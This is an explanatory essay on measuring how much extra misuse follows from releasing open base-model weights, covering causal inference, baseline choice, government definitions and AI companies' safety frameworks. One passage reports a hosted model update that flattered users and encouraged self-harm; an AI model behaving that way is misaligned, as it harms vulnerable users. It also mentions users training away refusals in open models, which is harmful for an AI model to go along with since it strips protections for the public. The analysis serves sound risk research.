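# Measuring how much extra misuse follows from releasing base model weights

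## Base models, open weights and the idea of a causal effect

In the debate over publishing AI models, marginal risk is the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it. The question arises for any technology that can be misused, but it matters more for a language model whose developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then run and change the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Some of these releases are base models, early versions that have not been trained to refuse requests. Estimating how much misuse such a release adds requires some knowledge of how developers build language models and how statisticians define a causal effect.

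### From base model to chatbot

A language model computes its output from its input using a very large set of numbers called weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes them as the values that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict each next token, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites several studies in which models acquired most of their core knowledge during pretraining.

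Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on the later stages of training, calls it a "glorified autocomplete" in his slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. For a harmless example in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in a gambling law, and finally that 2009 began on a Thursday. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, replied in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and served from January 2001 to January 2009.

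Both outputs contain the answer, but only the second model treated the words as a question. The training that makes this difference is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, the model goes on predicting tokens, but on examples of questions followed by good answers. Preference fine-tuning usually starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Another model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and training then adjusts the original model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the newest method, the model practises on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. Developers use the same methods to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A model that has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests is called a safety-tuned model.

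Tuned models differ in how far they have moved from their base models. OpenAI's 2022 *Aligning language models to follow instructions* says that tuning GPT-3 took less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, and that it mostly "unlocks" abilities the base model already had. Lambert puts the figure at about 5% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, and expects the share to keep growing. The base model is nearly all of a lightly tuned product, but it may lack some of the abilities that users see after heavy tuning.

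Many models sold as "base" have also already seen some questions and answers, so the label alone does not show how well a model will follow a request. VentureBeat noted, in its report on the release of Arcee AI's Trinity Large, that developers typically mix instruction data into the later phases of pretraining. *Trinity Large* describes three snapshots that Arcee, an American developer, published from a single training run: "TrueBase", taken after 10 trillion tokens and before any instruction data; "Base", taken after the full 17 trillion; and "Preview", which is lightly tuned and can chat.

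### Hosted models and open weights

With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and people use the model through a website or a programming interface. The developer sees what users send and can filter requests, close accounts or replace the model. With open weights, anyone can download the files. Developers often publish base and tuned versions together. For example, DeepSeek released its V4 models in preview in April 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists V4-Flash-Base beside V4-Flash. Releasing the weights does not make a model fully open source. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that training data and code usually stay private, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

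*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. This list is the usual starting point for describing what changes when a model's weights are released.

- **Broader access.** The weights are available to the public or close to it, since limits on who may use them are hard to enforce. Running a model still takes some expertise and enough computing power.
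- **Greater customisation.** Users can train the model further, shrink it to fit cheaper hardware, or cut parts out. They can also train away its refusals. Some hosted models allow further training too, on the provider's terms.
- **Local use.** People can run the model on their own machines without sending data to anyone, which suits a hospital with patient records and equally suits someone with a crime to hide.
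- **No recall.** A developer can ask websites to stop distributing the files, but the copies already downloaded remain, and their owners can pass them on.
- **Weak monitoring.** The developer does not see how people use the model. Companies that run open models for customers see something, and could cooperate with the developer, but nobody sees what happens on a private computer.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the fourth property with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month.

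A base release shares all five properties with a tuned release, because all five follow from possession of the files, but customisation works differently. Someone who wants to misuse a tuned open model has to get past its refusals first, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that users have altered for this purpose. A base model has no trained refusals to remove, but it doesn't reliably answer requests either. The user has to get answers from it by training it further or by writing text whose natural continuation is a useful answer. Whether this is harder than removing refusals is an empirical question, and it matters less when a developer publishes both versions on the same day, since a misuser can pick the more convenient one.

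### Defining the effect of a release

Program evaluation is the branch of statistics and economics that asks what a policy, a drug or a training scheme changed. Its standard language is that of potential outcomes, which goes back to work by Jerzy Neyman in the 1920s and Donald Rubin in the 1970s. Applied to a model release, it starts from an outcome Y, say the money lost to a certain kind of fraud in one country over two years. Y(1) is the value that Y takes if the developer releases the weights. Y(0) is the value it takes in the same country over the same two years if the developer does not. The effect of the release is

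Y(1) − Y(0).

Marginal risk is the expected value of this difference, where Y is total harm. It can be negative. For example, if the model helps banks detect fraud more than it helps fraudsters, the release lowers losses.

We can observe only one of the two terms. Rubin, in *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008), calls this the fundamental problem facing causal inference. Once the developer has released the model, no amount of data on actual fraud will reveal Y(0), the fraud that would have occurred without the release. Any figure for the effect of a release therefore includes an estimate of an outcome that nobody observed.

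Fraud may change after a release for reasons unrelated to it, so comparing fraud before and after can misstate the release's effect. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates the problem with a man who has a headache. He takes no aspirin, and the headache stays; later he takes one, and it goes. The man before and the man after count as two different units, each with two potential outcomes, and he observes only one for each. The headache might have gone without the aspirin. The comparison works only if nothing else would have changed in the meantime, an assumption Ding calls strong and fundamentally untestable. It is hardly believable for AI, because in the two years after a release, hosted models improve, other developers publish their own weights, and more people learn to use them.

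The definition of a causal effect also requires a precise treatment. Ding gives the example of obesity's effect on lifespan. People can lose weight by diet, exercise or surgery, and each may affect lifespan differently, so "the effect of losing weight" has no single value until the method is specified. "Releasing the base model" is ambiguous in the same way, since it might mean releasing the weights alone, or releasing them with a tuned version, instructions for further training and a licence that permits commercial use.

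### Why trials randomise people and not releases

Researchers can't measure how much access to a model helps one person complete a task, but they can estimate the average effect across a group. Each participant i has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with the model and Yᵢ(0) without it. The average effect over n participants is the sum of the differences Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), divided by n. This equals the average of all the Yᵢ(1) minus the average of all the Yᵢ(0), so researchers can estimate each average from a different set of people. They toss a coin for each participant to decide who gets the model. Those who get it are a random sample of the whole group, so their average result estimates what the group would have averaged if everyone had the model. The average result of the other participants estimates what the group would have averaged without it.

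Without random assignment, comparing treated and untreated people can make a harmful treatment look helpful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes a simulation of 500 patients for whom a treatment is harmful on average, with a true effect of about −0.5. When a doctor knows in advance whom the treatment will help and treats only those patients, the treated do better than the untreated by 2.17. When a doctor assigns treatment by flipping a coin, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. People who download a model are selected in a similar way to the first doctor's patients. They tend to be the ones who expect to gain from it, so comparing them with everyone else mixes the model's effect with their own skill and motivation.

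The average effect on misuse can be small even when a few people gain a lot. If one person in a hundred becomes 50 percentage points more likely to succeed and the other 99 gain nothing, the average effect is half a percentage point. A trial could easily miss an effect that small, even though that one person might account for all of the danger.

A developer cannot measure how much misuse a particular release causes by randomising that release. Athey and Imbens (2016) describe a similar problem with company mergers in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*. No randomised experiment can show how one particular firm would have fared without its merger, because there is only one such firm. A public release also happens only once. No country can serve as the untreated group, because files cross borders freely, and the developer cannot switch the release on and off to compare periods, because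 it cannot recall the weights. Randomising release decisions over a long series of models would not help much either, because each released model would change what people could already do by the time of the next decision.

A company has more ways to measure a causal effect when it hosts the model. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run trials of AI assistance. One recommended that companies treat phased launches as natural experiments, comparing early users with those still waiting. This comparison is harder with open weights because early users can share the files with everyone else.

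This breaks an assumption behind the simple comparison of averages, that one person's result does not depend on what another person receives. The assumption may not fully hold even in small trials. An interviewee expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in a drug trial, where patients without the drug can rarely get it, whereas someone told to use only web search can open a chatbot in another window. A randomised trial can therefore estimate only the effect of giving certain people access to a certain model while the world around them stays the same. That causal effect is useful to know, but the release decision concerns a different one.

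### Capability, uplift and harm

Capability is what a model can do by itself. Uplift is how much access to the model changes what people can do, compared with a stated alternative. Harm is the damage that results in the world. Debates about open models often confuse the three, and inconsistent use of the word "uplift" adds to the confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which is a change in capability. The paper prefers "treatment effect", on the grounds that "uplift" presumes an improvement. Access to a model can also leave people's performance unchanged or lower it.

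Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, ask for three conditions in every study to separate capability from uplift: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model alone, and people with the model. In an invented example, a model alone solves 60% of a set of computer puzzles, people with web search solve 20%, and people with the model solve 30%. The model is capable, but the uplift is only 10 percentage points because the participants failed to get the model to do much of what it could. A safety assessment that reported only the 60% would overstate what these people gained. A model-alone score can also understate the gain, when a person supplies the one step that the model keeps getting wrong.

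Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as performance with the model divided by performance without it, which is 1.5 in this example. When performance is a success rate, this is the risk ratio used in medicine. The ratio is easy to compare across tasks but doesn't show the starting point, since a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give a ratio of 5. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning sign of a new ability, though in a small trial one lucky participant could produce it.

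Measuring uplift on a task is still far from measuring harm. A large uplift does no damage if nobody with bad intentions attempts the task, or if those who do fail at another step that the model doesn't help with, while a small uplift can matter if thousands of people try. Kapoor and colleagues set out a six-step framework for assessing misuse risk and reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse. They found that in most cases the research did not clearly establish what open models added to the risk.

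The gap widens with time. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse how well users perform with AI today with how well they would perform a few years after a launch, once they had become better at using it. A trial conducted before release measures today's performance, but later performance is what matters for weights that nobody can recall. NTIA saw a similar problem for governments, because most research examines models that are already public, and the evidence that would justify withholding a model might therefore arrive only after its release.

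## Choosing what to compare the release with

Marginal risk is the difference between the world with a release and the world without it, so calculating it requires choosing a baseline, the set of tools people would have had anyway. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt one kind of online fraud (the numbers here are invented). With web search alone, 100 of them succeed. Adding hosted chatbots raises that to 150, and adding the open models already on the internet raises it to 170. A developer then publishes a new model in both base and tuned versions, and 192 succeed. If it had published only the tuned version, 190 would have succeeded.

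| Tools people have in the baseline | Frauds in the baseline | Frauds added | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search without AI | 100 | 92 | Everything AI has added, this release included |
| Web search and hosted safety-tuned models | 150 | 42 | All open models, old and new |
| The same, plus open models already available | 170 | 22 | This release |
| The same, plus the tuned version of the new model | 190 | 2 | The base version alone |

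Someone who wants to alarm the public can quote 92, someone who wants to reassure it can quote 2, and neither is lying.

The comparison with web search suits a police force or health ministry deciding how much to spend on defences, because it needs to know how much more misuse to expect now that AI exists, whichever model is responsible. The comparison is a poor guide to the effect of any single release, because 70 of the 92 extra frauds would have happened without this one.

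A legislator considering special rules for open weights needs to compare open models with hosted ones. The result depends heavily on how well the hosts' safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted release is inherently safer, and want analysts to examine how its safeguards fail. If people can easily bypass a hosted model's safeguards, fraudsters were already getting help from it, and releasing weights adds less misuse than one would expect from the provider's rules.

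Existing open models belong in the baseline for a planned release because nobody can recall them. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing open models before releasing it. The baseline needs a date because another developer may publish a stronger model between the test and the release.

A developer that has decided to publish weights and is choosing which version to upload needs the comparison with a tuned-only release. Of the four comparisons, only this one isolates the effect of what is peculiar to a base model, its lack of trained refusals. The difference can be negative, because some fraudsters may fail to get useful answers from a base model. If releasing the base version led to 180 frauds and releasing the tuned one led to 190, choosing the base version would prevent ten.

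Some disputes about open models are about which baseline to use. Kapoor and colleagues give an example from biosecurity, where one group of researchers found that open models could produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, and another pointed out that the information was already on the public internet. Both statements can be true, but the models' accuracy is evidence of marginal risk only if people could not have found the same facts by searching.

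### The US government's definition

In its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA defined marginal risks as the additional risks that widely available weights introduce compared with closed models or with other technologies. It set three conditions, and a risk must meet all of them. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must be greater with large general-purpose models than with search engines, other non-AI tools or smaller AI models. And it must come from future open models, in addition to any risk from those already released.

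These conditions correspond roughly to the first three rows of the table. A risk has to pass every comparison, so the marginal amount can be no larger than the smallest difference, which is 22 frauds in the example. An analyst who follows NTIA will therefore tend to report lower figures than one who compares the release only with web search. NTIA set no condition about base and tuned versions, so its definition gives no separate figure for the base file.

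NTIA notes that the comparison with existing open models matters most for policies that would restrict access to weights, because these work best on weights that are not yet public. Many organisations that commented to NTIA also favoured a marginal analysis, but their baselines differed. Meta proposed comparing open models with older technologies and with closed models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, added smaller models that carry similar risks and would be much harder to control.

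### Six steps for a complete analysis

Measuring extra misuse takes more than naming a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues use a six-step framework adapted from threat modelling, a computer security method for working out who might attack a system and how. Their examples include the automated search for software flaws.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency would go about finding software flaws very differently.
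2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long used automated tools such as fuzzers, which bombard a program with unusual inputs to see what breaks.
3. Describe the existing defences. Software companies put several layers of protection around their systems and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model.
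5. Consider how easily people could defend against any new risk. Defenders can run the same models on their own code, and researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzer.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between them.

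They judged the marginal risk to be low for software flaws, though considerable for sexual imagery made without consent. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reported that the company's Astra model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That changes the baseline of hosted models and puts the assumptions in the sixth step in doubt, so an analyst assessing an open release today would have to redo the analysis of software flaws.

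Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to check seven earlier studies, each on a different type of misuse, and found six incomplete. All seven identified a threat at least in part, but the studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence at the fourth step, which concerns marginal risk directly. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. A study may have been meant only to show that a model can do something. The incomplete studies could not establish that the marginal risk was large, but their gaps don't show that it was small.

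Even a complete analysis would not settle whether to release a model, because the framework can't be used to weigh risks against benefits and covers only the kinds of misuse someone has already thought of.

### Baselines before and after AI

Companies that build the most advanced models now publish safety frameworks, documents that set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. Many of these frameworks compare against a baseline, but not always the same one. Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide these baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed the companies' policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which kind they used.

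The label "pre-AI" is a little imprecise. People could already use GPT-4 in 2023, so a 2023 baseline is higher than one based on web search alone. Importantly, a pre-AI baseline stays fixed, while a post-AI baseline rises with every model that helps misusers more than earlier ones did.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes problems with both fixed and moving baselines in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). According to the Forum, a fixed historical standard is consistent, but it could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and it ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. A moving baseline avoids these problems but allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one. The Forum also notes that a single irresponsible developer can shift a moving baseline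 for everybody. It left the choice open, and its members, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, had each adopted a different approach.

### Company policies that refer to competitors

The moving baseline matters in practice when a company uses it to decide how strong its safeguards must be. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred to competitors' models, some only implicitly.

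The companies' wording varied. Microsoft promised to consider what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools such as internet search, and those tools may or may not include other companies' models. Google said it might change its security levels if a model's abilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Meta counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. This test is demanding because if two models would each make the same scenario possible, neither is necessary for it.

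OpenAI has the most explicit clause. In April 2025 it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, disclose the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that month.

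Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply such clauses reliably. A company would have to establish that a rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards to match would leave total risk about the same. Rivals keep many of their safeguards secret, and companies struggle to measure even their own models' abilities. Total risk might rise anyway, for example if people intent on misuse had not heard of the rival's model or could do more with two models than with one.

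Open weights remove some of these obstacles. Anyone can download the files, test what the model can do, and check whether it still refuses requests after further training. A powerful open release is therefore easier to cite under a competitor clause than a hosted model, so it could increase misuse of products unrelated to the released files.

Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Its early versions, as described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. By May 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, Anthropic had also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

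In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It reasons that if a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

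Anthropic may still defend a decision with a "marginal risk analysis", which it defines as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risks from a rival's model may be unavoidable for Anthropic but not for a government that can regulate both companies. If Anthropic relies partly on this argument while judging the industry's absolute risk to be high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

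Under the new policy, competitors' safety efforts can also raise the standard Anthropic sets for itself. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for that model's safety, it will match or exceed their efforts, and delay its own models until it does. If it is clearly in the lead, it will delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic admits that it will often not know which situation it is in, and a single such competitor without a strong safety case frees it from the promise to match the others. It may still choose to be more cautious than the policy requires. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

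OpenAI's clause may soon change too. In May, OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, as still the foundation of its approach. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was coming. On 1 September, OpenAI was still assessing Astra under the framework and linking to its April 2025 announcement.

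### How small increases add up

A numerical example shows the danger of a moving baseline. Suppose that 10% of people who attempt some harmful task succeed at first, and that each of five successive open releases raises the success rate by 15% relative to the previous release. Suppose also that a developer investigates any release that raises the success rate by more than 20%.

| Release | Success rate | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
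|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | | |
| 1 | 11.5% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 13.2% | 15% | 32% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 15% | 52% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 15% | 75% |
| 5 | 20.1% | 15% | 101% |

Every release passes, but success has doubled after five, because 1.15 to the fifth power is 2.01. Each 15% increase is also larger in absolute terms than the one before, rising from 1.5 percentage points for the first release to 2.6 for the fifth. Under a rule that capped the total increase over the start at 50%, the third release would have failed.

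A stricter limit on each release would slow the drift without stopping it. If each release added only 5%, success would double after 15 releases. Developers could meet such a limit by releasing models more often, with a smaller improvement each time. The drift is worse with several developers, since each can use up the permitted increase.

Near-simultaneous releases are even harder to account for. If two developers publish equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully argue that withholding its own model would have changed nothing, even though withholding both would have made a difference. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

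### Whether marginal reasoning excuses rising risk

Critics of marginal risk conclude from such cases that the concept excuses every developer, because each is responsible for only a small increase and so none has to stop, however high the total risk rises. Other industries seldom accept this reasoning. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

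However, a developer considering the fifth release cannot undo the first four. If it withholds the model and nobody else publishes a similar one, success stays at 17.5%, whereas publishing raises it to 20.1%. The decision is therefore about those 2.6 percentage points. A rule that limited only the total increase, say to 50% over the starting rate, would forbid a harmless sixth model because of the first five, but would have allowed a first release that raised success by 40% on its own.

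This reply is right about the single decision, but only if the developer counts everything its release changes, including other people's reactions. If the fifth release leads hosted rivals to relax their safeguards, and success rises to 22%, the effect of the release is 4.5 percentage points rather than 2.6. An analyst who compares the new model with existing ones while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed will miss the difference. Such reactions are a practical concern because competitor clauses state in advance that they may happen.

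A release can also add less misuse than a comparison of models suggests. If another developer would have published an equally capable model a month later, the release only brings the extra misuse forward by a month. Developers have an interest in believing this about their rivals, so the claim needs evidence, such as a rival's announced release date.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about who is deciding. Unlike the developer of the fifth release, a government that can set rules for all five can compare them with a world that has none. For that government, the doubling is the marginal effect of having no rule. NTIA similarly uses marginal risk to avoid treating open models more harshly than equally risky alternatives, but adds that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. A low marginal risk is a reason not to single out one developer,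 but someone else still has to address the total risk.

### Reporting a fixed and a moving baseline together

Reporting two figures for every release, the increase in success since a fixed date and the increase over what is already available, could serve both kinds of decision. In the example, the figures for the fifth release would be 101% and 15%. They would be 100% and 100% for a single release that doubled success from the start, and 101% and 0% for a harmless sixth release. The first figure is almost the same in all three cases, so it cannot show how much the latest release contributed. The second does show that, but for the fifth and sixth releases it doesn't show that success has doubled since the start.

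Anthropic already does something close to this. It defines its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons by what a team could do with a model but could not have done with the best AI of 2023. It also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Neither policy requires a pair of numbers like the one in the example, but together they show that a company can use a fixed baseline to judge danger and a moving one to argue about its own contribution.

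Comparing against the fixed baseline also produces larger effects, which are easier to detect in trials with people. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 11.5%, but only about 190 to detect a rise from 10% to 20.1%. Five trials of ordinary size, each comparing a new model with the previous one, could therefore all fail to detect an increase even if the success rate doubled over the series.

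Keeping the baseline fixed gets harder with time. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies retire their hosted models, so researchers may be unable to give participants the chatbots of 2023, although open models from that year are still available. The participants are a bigger problem, because people who have spent three years learning to work with AI keep those skills even when a researcher takes the new models away. Using success rates recorded in 2023 would avoid this problem but bring back the weakness of any before-and-after comparison.

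Two figures would also need a limit to be judged against. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and found that every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a stated limit, a company can report a 101% increase and release the weights anyway. If developers shared a limit, early releases would use up the allowance, and a later developer would have to stop even if its release added little risk. That could encourage developers to rush their releases.

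Even together, these two comparisons don't measure how much misuse the base model adds when the tuned version is also released. In the fraud example, the developer would report 92 extra frauds compared with web search and 22 compared with the tools already available, but readers couldn't tell from either figure that withholding the base weights while still publishing the tuned ones would prevent only two frauds.

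## What people would have used instead

The table of frauds assumed that everyone in a row used the same tools, but if a developer withheld a new open model, some users would run an older one, some would turn to a hosted chatbot and some would search the web. Economists call this substitution and have studied it closely in trials of job training and preschools, where people who don't get a place in one programme often find something similar elsewhere.

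### Control groups that find their own training

Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues (2000), in *Substitution and Dropout Bias in Social Experiments*, reanalysed an influential US experiment on classroom training that randomly assigned applicants to the programme or to a control group. People in the control group had good substitutes for the programme, and some people in the programme dropped out to pursue better alternatives. The two groups therefore differed less in the training they received than random assignment was meant to ensure, so comparing their average earnings did not show what the training was worth.

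Suppose that training raises a person's yearly earnings by $1,000, that 60% of the people offered a place in a programme complete it, and that 35% of the control group complete similar training elsewhere. The share of people trained differs by 25 percentage points between the groups, so their average earnings differ by only $250. That is a correct estimate of what the offer of a place added, but it is only a quarter of the value of the training itself. Heckman and colleagues warn against confusing the two, because a programme may do no better than its close substitutes even though all of them work. Likewise, if a control group with other chatbots does about as well as a group with a new model, chatbots in general may still add a lot to misuse.

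An effect measured in one place may also not hold where people have different alternatives. NYU DRI's *Our Research*, a New York University institute's list of papers, summarises a trial in South India that Jonathan Morduch, Shamika Ravi and Jonathan Bauchet analysed. The programme gave very poor households what they needed to start a new livelihood, but the researchers found no statistically significant lasting effect on consumption, income or assets. The households earned money from the new livelihood but gave up wages from other work. A very similar programme made a large difference elsewhere in South Asia, where wage work was a less attractive alternative. A model release might likewise add more misuse in a country whose residents cannot access the leading hosted models than in one where everybody already uses them.

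### The Head Start reanalysis

Head Start is a free US preschool programme for poor families, with about 900,000 children in 2013. In autumn 2002, researchers used a lottery to decide which of more than 4,000 applicants to offer a place. Children who were offered one scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests during preschool, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gain had faded by kindergarten. Many scholars and policymakers concluded that Head Start was ineffective, and some commentators wanted to abolish it.

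Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, reexamined the data on 3,571 of the children to see where they had spent their first year.

| First-year care | Children with an offer | Children without an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Head Start | 82.2% | 13.6% |
| Another preschool | 8.3% | 31.5% |
| Home | 9.5% | 55.0% |

Nearly a third of the children without an offer went to another preschool, and some got into Head Start anyway, presumably by applying to a different centre. Kline and Walters assume that an offer changes a family's choice only by drawing the child into Head Start, since it gives nobody a reason to switch between home and another preschool. On that assumption, the table shows that the offer moved about 69 in every 100 children into Head Start, 23 from other preschools and 46 from home. Other preschools therefore supplied 34% of the children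 whom the offer brought in.

For these children, Head Start raised first-year scores by an average of 0.247 standard deviations compared with where they would otherwise have been. The lottery results alone are not enough to estimate the effect separately for each alternative, because nobody knows which of the enrolled children would have gone to another preschool. Kline and Walters estimated the separate effects with a statistical model of how families choose, which relies on offers having changed some groups' choices more than others'.

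In Kline and Walters's 2016 version, the gain over home care is 0.370 standard deviations and the gain over other preschools is −0.093. Weighting each by its share gives

0.66 × 0.370 + 0.34 × (−0.093) ≈ 0.21,

somewhat below the 0.247 that comes directly from the lottery. The estimate for other preschools is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.21, so Head Start could be moderately better or worse than its rivals. The gain over home care is more secure. The 2015 version put it at about 0.35, and another team, using a different method and only one of the tests, got 0.21. Both teams found little or no gain over other preschools.

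So the single average combined a substantial effect on one group of children with roughly no effect on another. Kline and Walters nevertheless argue that the average is the right figure for deciding whether to offer more places, because it compares Head Start with what families would have chosen otherwise. Their argument holds only if people in the trial have the same alternatives as people outside it. Limiting a control group to web search, when people outside the trial can also use older open models, can mislead in the same way as comparing Head Start only with staying at home.

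Substitution also reduced the net cost of Head Start, because the government saves money when a child leaves another subsidised preschool. Without counting these savings, Kline and Walters estimated benefits of $1.10 for each dollar of net public spending. They estimated $1.84 under their preferred assumption, that a place in another preschool costs the government 75% as much as one in Head Start.

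Switching to open weights has a harmful side effect, because a fraudster who leaves a hosted model also leaves a provider that could have noticed the fraud and closed the account. An analyst can include this loss by counting an attempt as successful only if nobody stops it. Attempts that providers block then lower the success rate of hosted models.

### Weighting the alternatives

The calculation for Head Start works with any number of alternatives. For each one, take the share of users who would have chosen it and multiply by how much better they do with the new model. The sum is the average effect on users:

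Effect = Σₐ sₐ × (p − pₐ),

where sₐ is the share who would have used alternative a, pₐ is their success rate with it, and p is their success rate with the new model. Suppose the new model gives a success rate of 10%.

| What users would have used | Share of users | Success rate | Gain from the new model | Share × gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An older open model | 50% | 9% | 1 point | 0.5 points |
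| A hosted model | 30% | 7% | 3 points | 0.9 points |
| Web search | 20% | 5% | 5 points | 1.0 point |
| All users | 100% | 7.6% on average | | 2.4 points |

In this example, the true gain is 2.4 percentage points, or 24 extra successes among 1,000 users. Assuming that everyone would otherwise have used web search gives 5 points, more than twice the true gain. Assuming that everyone would have used the best alternative gives 1 point, which is too low because half the users would not have chosen it. People may not know that a better tool exists, or may lack a computer that can run it. The fifth of users with the worst alternative account for over 40% of the gain.

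An analyst who knows the success rates but not the share of users who would have chosen each alternative can still bound the effect. It must lie between the smallest gain and the largest, here between 1 and 5 percentage points. Moving 10% of all users from the older open model to web search adds 0.4 points to the estimate, so even a rough idea of the shares helps.

Finding out what people would have used instead is harder for misuse than for preschools. Kline and Walters had records of where the children went, but fraudsters rarely answer surveys, and nobody sees which models they run at home. Researchers can let volunteers choose their own tools and record the choices, but a volunteer with nothing to hide may choose a hosted model that a criminal would avoid.

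An analyst must also estimate each gain for the people who would have used that alternative. Suppose those who would have relied on web search are beginners, who succeed 1% of the time with it and 3% of the time with the new model. Their gain is 2 percentage points instead of 5, and the total falls from 2.4 to 1.8. The analyst also cannot assume that the keenest users gain the most. In Kline and Walters's study of Head Start, children who were less likely to enrol gained more when they moved there from home care.

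The formula also explains why the base version added only two frauds in the earlier example. If a developer publishes a tuned version on the same day, most people who download the base version would otherwise have used the tuned one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 fraudsters choose the base version, and it raises their success rate from 19% to 21%. The base version then adds two frauds, however much better it is than web search.

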